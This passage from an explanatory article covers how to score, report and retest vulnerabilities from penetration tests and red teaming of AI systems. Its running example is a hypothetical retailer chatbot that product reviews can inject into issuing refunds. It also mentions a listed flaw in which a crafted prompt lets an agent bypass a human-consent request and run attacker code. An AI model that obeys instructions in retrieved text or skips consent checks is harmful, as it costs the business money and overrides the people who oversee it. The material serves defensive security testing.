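A client can adjust the base score with threat metrics, which reflect what attackers are doing, and environmental metrics, which reflect its own systems. The retailer could lower the score if its payment system capped refunds. But FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification excludes the number of customers affected and the money lost from the score, so the retailer would have to consider these separately.

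OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8 by March 2026. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds ten "risk amplification factors", a threat multiplier and an allowance for existing safeguards. According to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a third-party summary, the factors include how many tools the agent can use, whether it can change its own instructions, and whether the vulnerability appears inconsistently, which makes it harder to detect.

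This suits the retailer's case better in one respect, because the refund tool counts towards the score. But OWASP warns that the scales are ordinal, meaning that they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. A factor rated twice as high does not necessarily add twice the risk, so the final score is less precise than its decimals suggest.

The two systems can also score unpredictability in opposite ways, both of them reasonable. A tester using CVSS may lower the score because the attack often fails, while AIVSS can raise it because defenders will find the fault harder to reproduce.

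Testers must also decide how to treat an attack that works only occasionally. IOActive promises to repeat its tests with different random seeds and settings "to separate durable failures from noise". This helps rule out a judge's errors, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts can still exploit a flaw that yields a real refund once in 100. It is better to report the consequence, the success rate and the likely number of attempts together. The retailer could then see that it needs to deal immediately with a rare attack that exposes its whole customer database, but can leave an equally rare one that costs $20 until later.

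### Weaknesses that cannot be patched

A software patch can remove a vulnerability completely. Once a developer adds a missing access check, the attack stops working no matter how many times the attacker tries. Retraining a model, or filtering its inputs for hostile text, usually only lowers the attack's success rate. If the retailer's rate fell from 1.5% to 0.15%, an attacker would need 1,000 attempts to have the same 78% chance of a refund that 100 attempts gave before. The repair would still be worthwhile if each attempt cost the attacker money or risked detection.

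Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known AI weaknesses have no complete fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for image classifiers for over a decade but have made little progress in preventing them. This could be an argument against penetration testing of models, since clients pay for tests partly to learn what to repair.

Sinha and colleagues reply that ordinary security has the same problem. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors that lets one program infer another's secrets, and it has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is inherently insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers still consider processors and networks worth testing. They patch the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out, and add further layers of protection.

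The reply is convincing for AI systems but less so for models on their own. The retailer can enforce a refund limit whatever the model does. A developer that only supplies the model has no refund tool to limit and has to rely mostly on lowering the success rate. If it has also published the model's parameters, it cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

Sinha and colleagues therefore advise testers to report an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific case as a separate vulnerability. Security specialists already do this with two public catalogues, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for classes and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) for cases. Prompt injection has its own CWE entry. In August 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE listed a vulnerability in a set of Amazon tools for AI agents that could let a crafted prompt bypass a request for human consent and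 run an attacker's code. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 fixes that vulnerability, but prompt injection remains a problem in general.

For the retailer, the class would be "the model sometimes follows instructions in text it retrieves", and the case would be "a product review can cause a refund". Requiring an employee to approve refunds could close the case, but the class would stay open as a warning to anyone who later connects another tool. Testers should define a case by the attacker's route and its consequence, not by the wording of the prompt. Otherwise, a developer could close a case by blocking one prompt, even though an attacker could reword it and get the same result.

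### Checking a repair

After a software patch, a tester can often check the fix by repeating the attack once. One repeat is not enough when the attack seldom worked before the change. Suppose the retailer changes its chatbot's instructions, and the testers repeat their 200 attempts without getting a single refund. This result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the change had made no difference and three of the 400 attempts were going to succeed anyway, all three would be among the first 200 about 12% of the time.

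A short retest is enough for an attack that succeeds more often. If an attack worked 40% of the time before the repair and the repair had no effect, ten independent attempts would all fail only 0.6% of the time. The number of attempts in a retest should therefore depend on the original success rate. The contract should allow for this, since a fixed half-day retest may be too short for the attacks with the lowest success rates.

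The retest should use the same attacks, settings, judge and criterion of success as the original test, or the two success rates will not be comparable. IOActive offers to retest "with the same harness" and lists a lower success rate for prompt injection among the outcomes a client can expect. Because the old attacks are a fixed list, the testers should also search for new ones that work against the repaired system. They should also check that honest customers can still get refunds.

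If the fix is a firm limit in the payment system, the testers can check it directly, as the clinic's testers did with the email tool, and do not need to estimate how often the model misbehaves. When the provider changes the model, they should repeat any test that depends on the model's behaviour, because the new version may respond differently.

These differences also make fix rates, the share of findings that clients have fixed, hard to interpret. If a firm reports that clients fixed 80% of the findings from its language model tests, it could mean that those attacks no longer work, that they work less often, or only that the clients marked the findings as closed. A firm that quotes such a figure should say which it means, how long the clients had, and whether anyone retested the fixes. It should also report separately any weaknesses that clients chose to accept.

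### What a reader can conclude

Penetration testing, adversarial testing and red teaming each have a typical form of report, though a report's title doesn't reliably indicate its contents. The table lists the two meanings of red teaming separately and applies to competently done tests.

| Typical report | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A stated attacker could exploit these weaknesses, with these consequences | How often the attacks work, unless the testers repeated them, and what the team did not find |
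| Adversarial testing | The model failed at this rate on these inputs, according to this judge | How it would respond to other attacks, and what a failure would cost |
| Red team exercise in cybersecurity | The team did or did not reach its goal, and the defenders did or did not notice | Weaknesses that the team had no need to use |
| AI red teaming | The system can produce these kinds of harmful or faulty behaviour | How common they are, unless the testers measured it, and often whether an attacker could profit |

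A reader can be most confident about a reproduced success. As Kaur notes, it shows that the model can produce a harmful output, which no number of failed attempts can rule out. A report of no successful attacks needs more supporting detail. If the retailer's testers found nothing, the retailer should ask how many attempts they made, which attacks they used, how accurate the judge was, and whether the same attacks had worked on a system known to be vulnerable.
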